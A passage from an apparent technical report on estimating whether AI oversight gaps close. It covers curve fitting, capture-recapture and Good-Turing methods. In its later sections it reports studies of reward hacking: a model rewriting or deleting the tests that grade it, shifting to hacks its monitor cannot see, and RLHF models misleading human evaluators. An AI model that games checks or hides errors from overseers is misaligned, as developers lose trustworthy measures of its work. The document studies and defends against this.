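|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted exponent, b | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| Misfit | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The usual 95% interval contains every floor whose misfit is within 3.84 of the lowest. This is equivalent to the cutoff of 1.92 log-likelihood units in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025), because a one-unit drop in log-likelihood raises the misfit by two. Here the interval runs from 0 to about 0.13. Although these data favor convergence about as strongly as data could, they are compatible with more than one output in eight staying wrong permanently. Adding 400 labels at round 50, again exactly on the curve,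 narrows the interval to between 0 and about 0.05.

The middle row shows why: a steeper exponent can offset a higher floor, so the early points constrain the combination but not the floor itself. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) calls a parameter practically identifiable if the actual, noisy data restrict it to a finite range. The floor of an error rate must lie between 0 and 1 even before anyone collects data, so for oversight the more useful test is whether the range is narrow enough to affect a decision.

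The interval also depends on which family of curves is fitted. A power law with a floor of 0.14 fits these points badly enough to be ruled out, but the exponential curve in the earlier table has a floor of 0.15 and a misfit of only 1.4 to the same points. A floor ruled out for one family may therefore still be possible for another.

Real studies show the same trade-off. When He and colleagues fixed the floor at 0, 0.10 and 0.15, the exponent for environments was 0.36, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively. The exponents for tasks and attempts also moved, but the order of the three, which is all that He and colleagues claim, stayed the same. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) also fixed its floor and reports that a different value mainly rescaled one exponent. Robustness to the choice of floor doesn't help a study of oversight, whose purpose is to estimate the floor.

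In their profiling, He and colleagues measured misfit on the logarithm of the loss minus the assumed floor. This is worth avoiding because lowering the assumed floor compresses these logarithms, which makes the residuals smaller and can favour low floors. It seems to have done little harm in their case, since a second fit in the original units moved their exponents by less than 0.01, but misfits at different floors are easier to compare in the original units.

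If the gap never rises, its floor can't be higher than the lowest gap anyone has reached, apart from measurement noise. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses this limit to test how much its results depend on the floor, running the analysis with an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte and again with 0.638, the lowest loss a reference model had achieved. A researcher who has to assume a floor could do the same and report both results.

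### Why a floor of exactly zero is hard to test

An error rate can't be negative, so the lowest possible floor is zero, and the usual test is unreliable at that limit. If the true floor is zero and the fit can go below zero, noise will put about half the estimates above zero and half below. Constraining the fit to zero or above turns all the negative estimates into exactly zero. An estimate of zero is therefore common, and it is only weak evidence that the true floor is zero, because small positive floors often produce it too.

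The correct 5% threshold also changes, from 3.84 to 2.71. Adding a floor to the curve can reduce the misfit only when the estimated floor is positive, so a reduction of more than 3.84 happens by chance in about 2.5% of cases instead of 5%. *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size* (2026) analyzes a related problem, the depletion of a finite population, where the strength of the depletion can't be negative. In large samples, the evidence reduces to a single normally distributed number whose mean is that strength.

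With only eight rounds, a safer method is to simulate many sets of measurements from the best-fitting curve with no floor, fit both curves to each set, and count how often adding a floor improves the fit at least as much as it did with the real data. The simulation needs to include variation between runs as well as label noise.

The difficulty disappears when the gap is proxy minus gold, because that difference can be negative. For an error rate, the researcher can let the fitted floor go below zero and report, say, −0.02 with its interval, even though values below zero have no physical meaning.

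No version of the test can prove that the floor is zero, so the researcher should report the highest floor consistent with the data and compare it with a margin chosen in advance, as when testing whether a gap has closed.

### Choosing between curves

The Akaike information criterion, which Engels and colleagues used to choose between curves for their oversight games, adds 2 points for every extra parameter. This penalty is sensible for prediction near the data, but it causes a problem here because the floor is the extra parameter. Suppose the eight measured gaps lay exactly on the exponential curve with its floor of 0.15. The curve to zero would have a misfit of only 1.4, less than the penalty for a floor, so the criterion would favor the curve to zero even though the measurements were perfect and the true gap levels off above zero. Criteria with a larger penalty, such as the Bayesian information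 criterion that He and colleagues used, lead to this mistake more often when data are scarce.

The pattern of the residuals can reveal the mistake. Measurements from the second curve would fall below the first curve in rounds 3 to 6 and above it in rounds 7 and 8. This would look like noise in one run, but if it appeared in ten runs, the first curve would be wrong. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for such trends before spending a larger budget based on a fit, because they can reveal a changing slope or floor. He and colleagues tested for correlation between neighbouring residuals and found none, although with six points per curve, the test would detect only the strongest patterns.

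Researchers also need to be sure that they have found the best fit. The standard software starts from a grid of guesses and improves each until it stops getting better, which can miss the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) introduces a slower search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. On four published collections of language-model training runs, the standard method's misfit was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

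The prediction was still uncertain after finding the best fit. On synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the minimum misfit gave estimates that differed 75-fold for the computing power a model would need to reach the same loss, when extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run. On the four real collections, estimates from curves that fit at least as well as the standard method's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits. Their ranges don't include variation between seeds, so the real uncertainty is larger.

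Bootstrapping can hide the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language-model scaling. The reanalysis found that the fitting software had stopped too early on the resampled data, which made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow.

### What happened when researchers kept training

The best test of a curve is to fit it to the early rounds and check how well it predicts the late ones. Leaving out middle rounds is a much weaker test, because both curves in the example would predict round 5 well from rounds 4 and 6.

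Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran this test on a very large scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted curves to the results from the first 50,000 GPU (graphics processor) hours, then continued training to 100,000. The pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

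| Part of the run used for fitting | Ceiling from a power law | Ceiling from an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The first power law predicted that the gap, measured as the shortfall from a perfect score, would close completely, but it stuck at about 35 points. The two formulas become almost the same at high compute, so the error came from fitting the power law to the early part of the run as well. It found the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to later data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. Any researcher can therefore check a fit by dropping a few early rounds, and a large change in the gap's estimated floor is a bad sign.

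Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. They chose S-shaped curves partly because these fitted their own runs well, so the result supports using those curves for this kind of training more than for oversight.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, got a less clear result when they compared the same S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Over 200 training steps, both typically fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued two runs of the same base model to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run that also included coding problems levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted, on several benchmarks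 and on average.

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. Either formula would fit well over such a range, so an excellent fit is little evidence for one over the other.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits ceilings only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, because no others had begun to level off. Fitting ceilings for larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) has better evidence for its ceiling. It measures how far ahead models can reason without writing out the steps, and one model had reached 75 steps, close to its fitted ceiling of about 82. A ceiling just above the last measurement is much easier to trust than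 one far beyond it, though the study chose its curve by how well it fitted the existing data.

Lourie and colleagues show that an estimated floor can be far off when the curve hasn't started to flatten. They fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples of training runs, all of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. In a comparison of two language model designs, the one that was worse at every tested size eventually overtook the other on the extrapolated curves when each had its own floor, but not when they shared one. Two oversight methods could swap places in the same way, so a researcher comparing them should rely mainly on the rounds that both have completed.

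Even a well-estimated floor applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. Khatri and colleagues raised one fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the quality of the verifier, the program or model that marks the answers, among the factors that can move a ceiling. A fixed gap may therefore mean that the developer needs a better overseer, not that oversight has reached its limit. It may also come from the measurements, since a judge's false alarms produce a floor by themselves.

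### Estimating undiscovered flaws from the rate of discovery

Software engineers have extrapolated curves like these for decades with reliability growth models, which use the number of faults found so far to estimate how many remain. If m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, the number remaining is the total minus m(t). For oversight, the faults could be exploits in a grader and t could be the number of attacks.

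*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) distinguishes models with a finite number of faults from infinite models, in which repairs can introduce new ones. The choice matters a great deal. Here are two models of how many new exploits an attacker finds in each round, one with 100 exploits in total and one in which the total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds:

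| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total so far | Expected in rounds 6 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite number of exploits | 40 | 24 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 92 | 8 |
| No limit | 40 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 92 |

Counts like these vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about five when the expected count is 24, so five rounds can't reliably distinguish the models. At round 5, the first model implies that the work is nearly finished, while the second implies that it is half done and will continue well past round 50.

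The number of remaining flaws also isn't the same as the risk they pose, since a hundred flaws that nobody triggers may matter less than one that everybody does. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) covers work by Bishop that connects the two with a worst-case bound. Suppose a flaw succeeds in a fraction λ of attacks and somebody repairs it as soon as it appears. The chance that it survives t attacks is about e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to later attacks is λe^(−λt), which can never exceed 1 ÷ (e × t). If there were N flaws at the start, then

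Expected attack success rate after t attacks ≤ N ÷ (e × t)

With 100 flaws and 10,000 attacks, the bound is about 0.37%. It doesn't depend on how common the flaws are, and it tends to zero as t grows. So if the gap levels off above zero, at least one of these assumptions must be false: the number of flaws is finite, every repair is complete and creates no new flaws, and later attacks resemble earlier ones. Repeated patching often violates them, for instance when a patch adds code that other attacks can exploit.

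Engineers have never found one of these models that predicts well on every project. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) calls predictive validity the hardest criterion. It fits each model to the failures up to some date and compares the prediction with the later count. The models' accuracy varied between projects and over the course of each project.

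Some of the failures come from the data. Several reports can describe the same fault, so engineers have to identify the underlying faults before counting them. The 2022 study also warns that the models may give unreasonable results unless the data already show a trend towards fewer failures. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) adds that testing should reflect realistic use in the field.

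All three problems are worse for AI oversight. The SocioHack experiment showed that an old loophole can be mistaken for a new one when it is reworded. The discovery rate falls whether the attacker has run out of ideas or the grader has no flaws left to find, so researchers should count attacks instead of rounds and bring in a fresh attacker before trusting the decline. And a model that keeps learning from its rewards won't keep attacking the way it did during testing.

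### Changes after the last round

A confidence interval for the floor covers noise in the labels, differences between runs if the researcher repeated them, and uncertainty about the curve's parameters. It assumes that the process behind the first rounds will continue in later ones. Fitting a curve can't confirm this, because the evidence would have to come from rounds that haven't happened.

The assumption can fail even when nobody changes anything. Wu and Tang's models, for example, went back to hacking partway through training. One popular training recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable after about 6,000 GPU hours, and their own starting recipe after about 3,500. An S-shaped curve can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't predict a collapse.

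Developers also change the process on purpose when they install a stronger model, replace the judge or move to harder tasks. Each change can alter the floor and the slope, so researchers should fit separate curves to the rounds before and after it unless they have checked that both sets follow the same curve.

How far ahead a curve has already predicted correctly is a reasonable guide to how far to trust it. If a curve fitted to the first eight rounds correctly predicted rounds 9 to 16, it has been tested up to twice the effort it was fitted on. That gives some support to its prediction for round 32 but very little to its prediction for round 500. Researchers can also watch for causes of trouble that the curve doesn't account for. In Khatri and colleagues' unstable runs, a growing share of answers hit the length limit before the model had finished. Once that share reached 10% to 15%, performance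 typically deteriorated and didn't recover without intervention.

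## Detecting errors that move to where nobody measures

Oversight can push a system from errors that a measure counts to errors that it misses. A curve fitted to that measure will then fall smoothly while the system hardly improves. To detect this, a researcher needs a second measure that is independent of the first and not used in training. If the gap is closing, the second measure has to fall too.

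Here are three invented outcomes in which oversight cuts the counted errors by the same amount:

| Errors per 1,000 outputs | Before | Improvement carries over | Improvement is narrow | Errors are displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the first measure counts | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors it misses | 50 | 10 | 50 | 110 |
| All errors | 150 | 30 | 70 | 130 |

In the last column, counted errors fall by 80 while missed errors rise by 60, so oversight has displaced three quarters of the errors it seemed to remove. Missed errors can also rise for other reasons, so the comparison needs a control run without the overseer, as with secret planted exploits.

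### What counts as an independent measure

Overseers who agree may share a mistake. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four AI models search US companies' annual reports for debt covenants, the financial limits that lenders set for borrowers. All four read the same selected passages under the same rules. Gun then had other AI models read a sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no numerical limit did contain one. Of the reports that had a limit, about one in eight were missed by all four models. All 16 of these misses in the sample came from a rule the models shared, such as the one for selecting passages.

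Gun explains that each answer combines the truth, an error common to all the models and an error specific to one model. Comparing two answers cancels the truth and the common error, so neither can be inferred from agreement between models. When Gun changed a shared rule so that limits in attached contracts also counted, each model flagged 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more reports, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

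The outside readers were also AI models, but they helped because they read different text. Changing only the type of judge may help less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged items that a specialised decision model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because judges that follow a clearly worded criterion will all disagree with a label that departs from it.

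A second measure can also use a different signal. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) looks for hacking in the training updates that a model's answers would produce, not in the text. On coding tasks it reached an F1 score of about 80%, compared with 10% for a monitor that read the model's reasoning. F1 is high only if a detector finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. But the method sorts answers into two groups that tend to be similar in size, so its score dropped once more than 90% of answers were hacks. A researcher relying on it could therefore miss hacking when it is most common.

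### Four signs and their innocent explanations

Without a good second measure, researchers can still look for indirect signs of displacement. Each has an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Counted errors fall but gold errors don't | The counted errors were a small part of the total, or there are too few gold labels to show the fall | Calculate how far the gold rate should have fallen and whether the sample could show it |
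| The mix of error types shifts | Oversight removed one type and left the others alone | Compare counts per 1,000 outputs, not shares |
| New types make up a growing share of errors | People searched harder or sorted errors more finely | Keep the search effort fixed and re-sort all the rounds together |
| The worst outputs get worse while the average improves | There are too few bad outputs to measure, or the tasks became harder | Use the same tasks and choose the measure of the worst outputs in advance |

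A shift in the mix of errors is the easiest pattern to misread as displacement. Suppose a system makes 90 formatting errors and 10 factual errors per 1,000 outputs, and oversight cuts the formatting errors to 10. Factual errors rise from 10% of all errors to 50%, even though their number hasn't changed. A growing list of error types, such as the SocioHack loopholes, isn't enough to show displacement either.

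Detecting the last sign requires large samples. The worst 1% of 500 outputs is only five, so one unusual answer can move the result. Comparing whole distributions uses more of the data, and this is how Wolf and colleagues noticed proxy and gold scores diverging at high KL distances.

### A penalty that removed only the visible hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues tested displacement directly by building tasks in which the overseer could see some versions of a hack but not others. They had defined the hacks themselves, so they could count both the visible and the hidden versions.

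The main experiment trained the model Qwen3-8B in *Countdown-Code*, where it has to combine numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the test that grades it. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number must be used once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every always-passing test and none of the other hacks. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked 4.7% of the time and deleted the use-once rule 1.6% of the time.

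Without intervention, training led the model to use tests that always pass in most of its answers. When flagged answers were penalized, the model stopped using these tests entirely, but it deleted the rule in about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

The penalised model hacked less than the one trained without intervention, so displacement was only partial. But it hacked more than five times as often as before training, while the monitor measured a rate of zero. Ward and colleagues also worked out which version a developer would choose if they saw only the reward and the visible hacks. Excluding models trained with the paper's own method, the developer would choose a penalised model that hacked 28% of the time.

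The same thing happened in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M. In one task, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed reward pays extra for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags all of these except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, whether flagged answers were penalised or discarded, almost all the remaining hacks were ones the monitor missed.

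These experiments show that displacement can happen but don't measure how often. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail this way. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were also simple rules, and an AI monitor might have less clearly defined blind spots.

### How the routing method fared

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward. They add two groups of neurons to the model. When the monitor flags an answer, training updates only the "forget" group. Otherwise it updates both groups. After training, the developer deletes the forget group, which ideally removes the hacking too. Because evading the monitor doesn't increase the reward, training doesn't favour hacks that the monitor misses.

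In the main experiment, the model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of answers during training. After the deletion, its total hacking rate was 1.6%. On a version of the task without loopholes, it solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Deleting neurons wasn't enough by itself, since the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion when both groups had learned from every answer.

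The hidden hacks never took hold even before the deletion. One likely reason is that the model was already earning full reward from the visible hack and had little to gain by looking for another. This reason can't explain the toy tasks in which the model kept using invisible hacks throughout training.

Ward and colleagues also tried the trained models on LeetCode programming problems with editable tests, where another cheat is to write the expected answers straight into the program:

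| Training on *Countdown-Code* | Expected answers written in | Always-passing tests | Replaced tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| No intervention | 31.2% | 19.2% | 7.1% |
| Penalty | 28.8% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| Routing, after deletion | 7.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The penalised model avoided always-passing tests here too, but it wrote in the expected answers about as often as the model trained without any intervention. That rate comes from three runs, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the comparison is rough.

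Routing did not always work. In a toy task about addition, Ward and colleagues reversed which words the monitor could see, and the routed model then hacked about 60% of the time. About four fifths of the early hacks in that task had contained "indeed", which only the original monitor could see, so the reversed monitor probably had too few examples. In a version of a sorting task that favoured cheating even more strongly, the model attempted the hack on every prompt and never practised the honest solution, so the deletion left nothing useful. Routed models also often did worse at the intended task than penalised ones.

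Inoculation prompting is a simpler method. During training, it adds an instruction that permits or even requests hacking, then drops the instruction afterwards. It matched routing when only half the *Countdown-Code* prompts allowed hacks, but not when all of them did.

### When the overseer is a person

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human feedback shifts errors in the same way, to where people miss them. They trained one model to answer two-option questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. For the stories, the reward came from a model of human judgements, built either for this task or from general chat preferences. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of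 their own.

The 35 evaluators of the story answers had three minutes to judge each one, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
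|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. To keep the last row fair, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If half of all answers are wrong throughout, the first column means that people catch about 30 wrong answers in every 100 before training and 17 afterwards. A developer counting caught errors would see them fall by about two fifths, even though the model was making just as many. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

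Later work weakens this as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they couldn't score answers for correctness. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore make its answers more convincing but not more accurate. On the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

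Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. But when they kept the newer model and withheld part of the text again, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking still didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain the hacking. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either.

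The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors while approving of it more, but they don't establish that this happens when the reward model and the model in training both have the information they need.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

These experiments could count hidden errors because the researchers had the right answers or knew all the hacks. Without that information, the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

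Suppose two teams search the same system independently. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws, its own 30 imply a total of 100:

Estimated total = flaws in first search × flaws in second search ÷ flaws found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together, the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves about 42 unseen. Geer (*The Undiscovered*, 2015) recommends a version that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives a total of 97. The standard error is about 16, so even if the assumptions hold, the total could plausibly be from 65 to 130.

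Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If another 100 flaws were invisible to both teams, the lists and the estimate would not change. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are harder for both teams to find. If each team finds 60% of 50 easy flaws and 10% of 150 hard ones, each finds about 45 flaws, with 19 or 20 in common, and the estimate is about 104 when the true total is 200. AI searchers may be especially prone to missing the same flaws. When Kohli had nine models judge 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

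Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If six of the second team's 30 flaws were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 40 × 24 ÷ 12, or 80. Two teams that agree to search different areas will find few flaws in common, which also inflates the estimate.

Software engineers have tested these methods on documents with known defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, found that the estimates tended to be too low and were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended a model that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

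Geer suggested having at least three independent teams try to break into the same software. This would also suit AI red teams, provided they all attack the same saved model and don't share findings. Developers would have to leave the flaws unrepaired until every team had finished. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) adds that the resulting estimate may be of little use if the code changes quickly.

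### Estimating the chance of a new type

A single log of errors can also show how much is still unseen. If many types of error have appeared only once, there are probably more that haven't appeared yet. Good–Turing estimation turns this into a formula:

Chance that the next error is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of errors logged

If 18 of 200 logged hacks belong to types seen only once, the estimated chance that the next hack is of an unseen type is 18 ÷ 200, or 9%. If another eight types appeared exactly twice, the standard error is about three points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. With 200 hacks and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 36 points, which is too wide to be much use. Reducing that to five points would take more than 10,000 hacks.

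A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many types are missing:

Unseen types ≈ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

In this example it gives 18² ÷ 16, or about 20.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought both formulas to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software in search of crashes. In one case, a fuzzer tested an image library and recorded which path each input took through the code:

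| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Share of paths found, as estimated then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

The estimated total number of paths was less steady than this suggests, falling from about 6,400 at 12 hours to about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of a week, Böhme's fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the second estimate. The fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier successes, so its inputs aren't independent draws. The attacks of an AI agent that learns as it goes aren't independent either.

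The fuzzer never made the library crash. A crash would have counted as a new type, so the chance that the next input produces a new type is also an approximate upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to deployed machine learning systems and also includes situations that have appeared too rarely to test properly.

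For oversight, the log has to come from a single saved version of the system, because further training can change which hacks it uses. Counting reworded hacks as separate types raises the estimate, and merging hacks that work by different mechanisms lowers it.

### Withholding a check at random

Researchers can also measure what a check does by sometimes leaving it out. Suppose a developer uses several overseers, one of which sends faulty work back for revision. On a random tenth of tasks, the developer removes that overseer and keeps the rest. People who don't know which tasks had the check then give gold labels to the final work from both groups. Here are some invented results:

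| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the check looks for | 2% | 12% |
| Other errors | 9% | 4% |

The check lowers the rate of the errors it looks for by 10 percentage points but raises the rate of other errors by 5, so half of its apparent benefit is displacement. This could happen if the system revises its work in ways that hide a problem instead of fixing it. With 1,000 tasks in each group, the 5-point rise has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

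Before it submits its first attempt, the system must not be able to tell whether the check is present. Otherwise it might behave better on the checked tasks, and the comparison would mix the effect of the check with the effect of being watched. The developer can test this by asking the system, or a separate classifier, to guess which tasks have the check. The guesses should be no better than chance.

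Withholding the check from individual tasks can't reveal habits that the model learned in training, because a model that has learned to avoid the check will produce the same first attempts whether or not the check is present. To measure these habits, the developer has to randomly assign whole training runs to include or omit the check, then compare the finished models.

Ward and colleagues varied the share of detectable hacks that their monitor flagged during training, from all of them down to a tenth, choosing at random which to skip. At every level, routing left less hacking than a penalty did, but it often led to worse results on the intended task.

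### Errors beyond every measure

A second measure, a second search and a withheld check all depend on somebody recognising an error when it appears. Böhme notes that the fuzzing estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Red teams have the same limit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. A red team's findings depend on its members, instructions and tools.

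Using several kinds of search helps because each can reach flaws that the others miss. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a condition under which searching eventually works. Each round has a minimum chance that somebody finds and fixes a flaw that has survived until then. If these minimum chances add up to infinity over all future rounds, somebody will eventually fix the flaw. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, even though they keep shrinking. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their total is finite, and the flaw has a 50% chance of surviving forever. For a flaw that no test, person or incident report can reveal, the chance is zero in every round.
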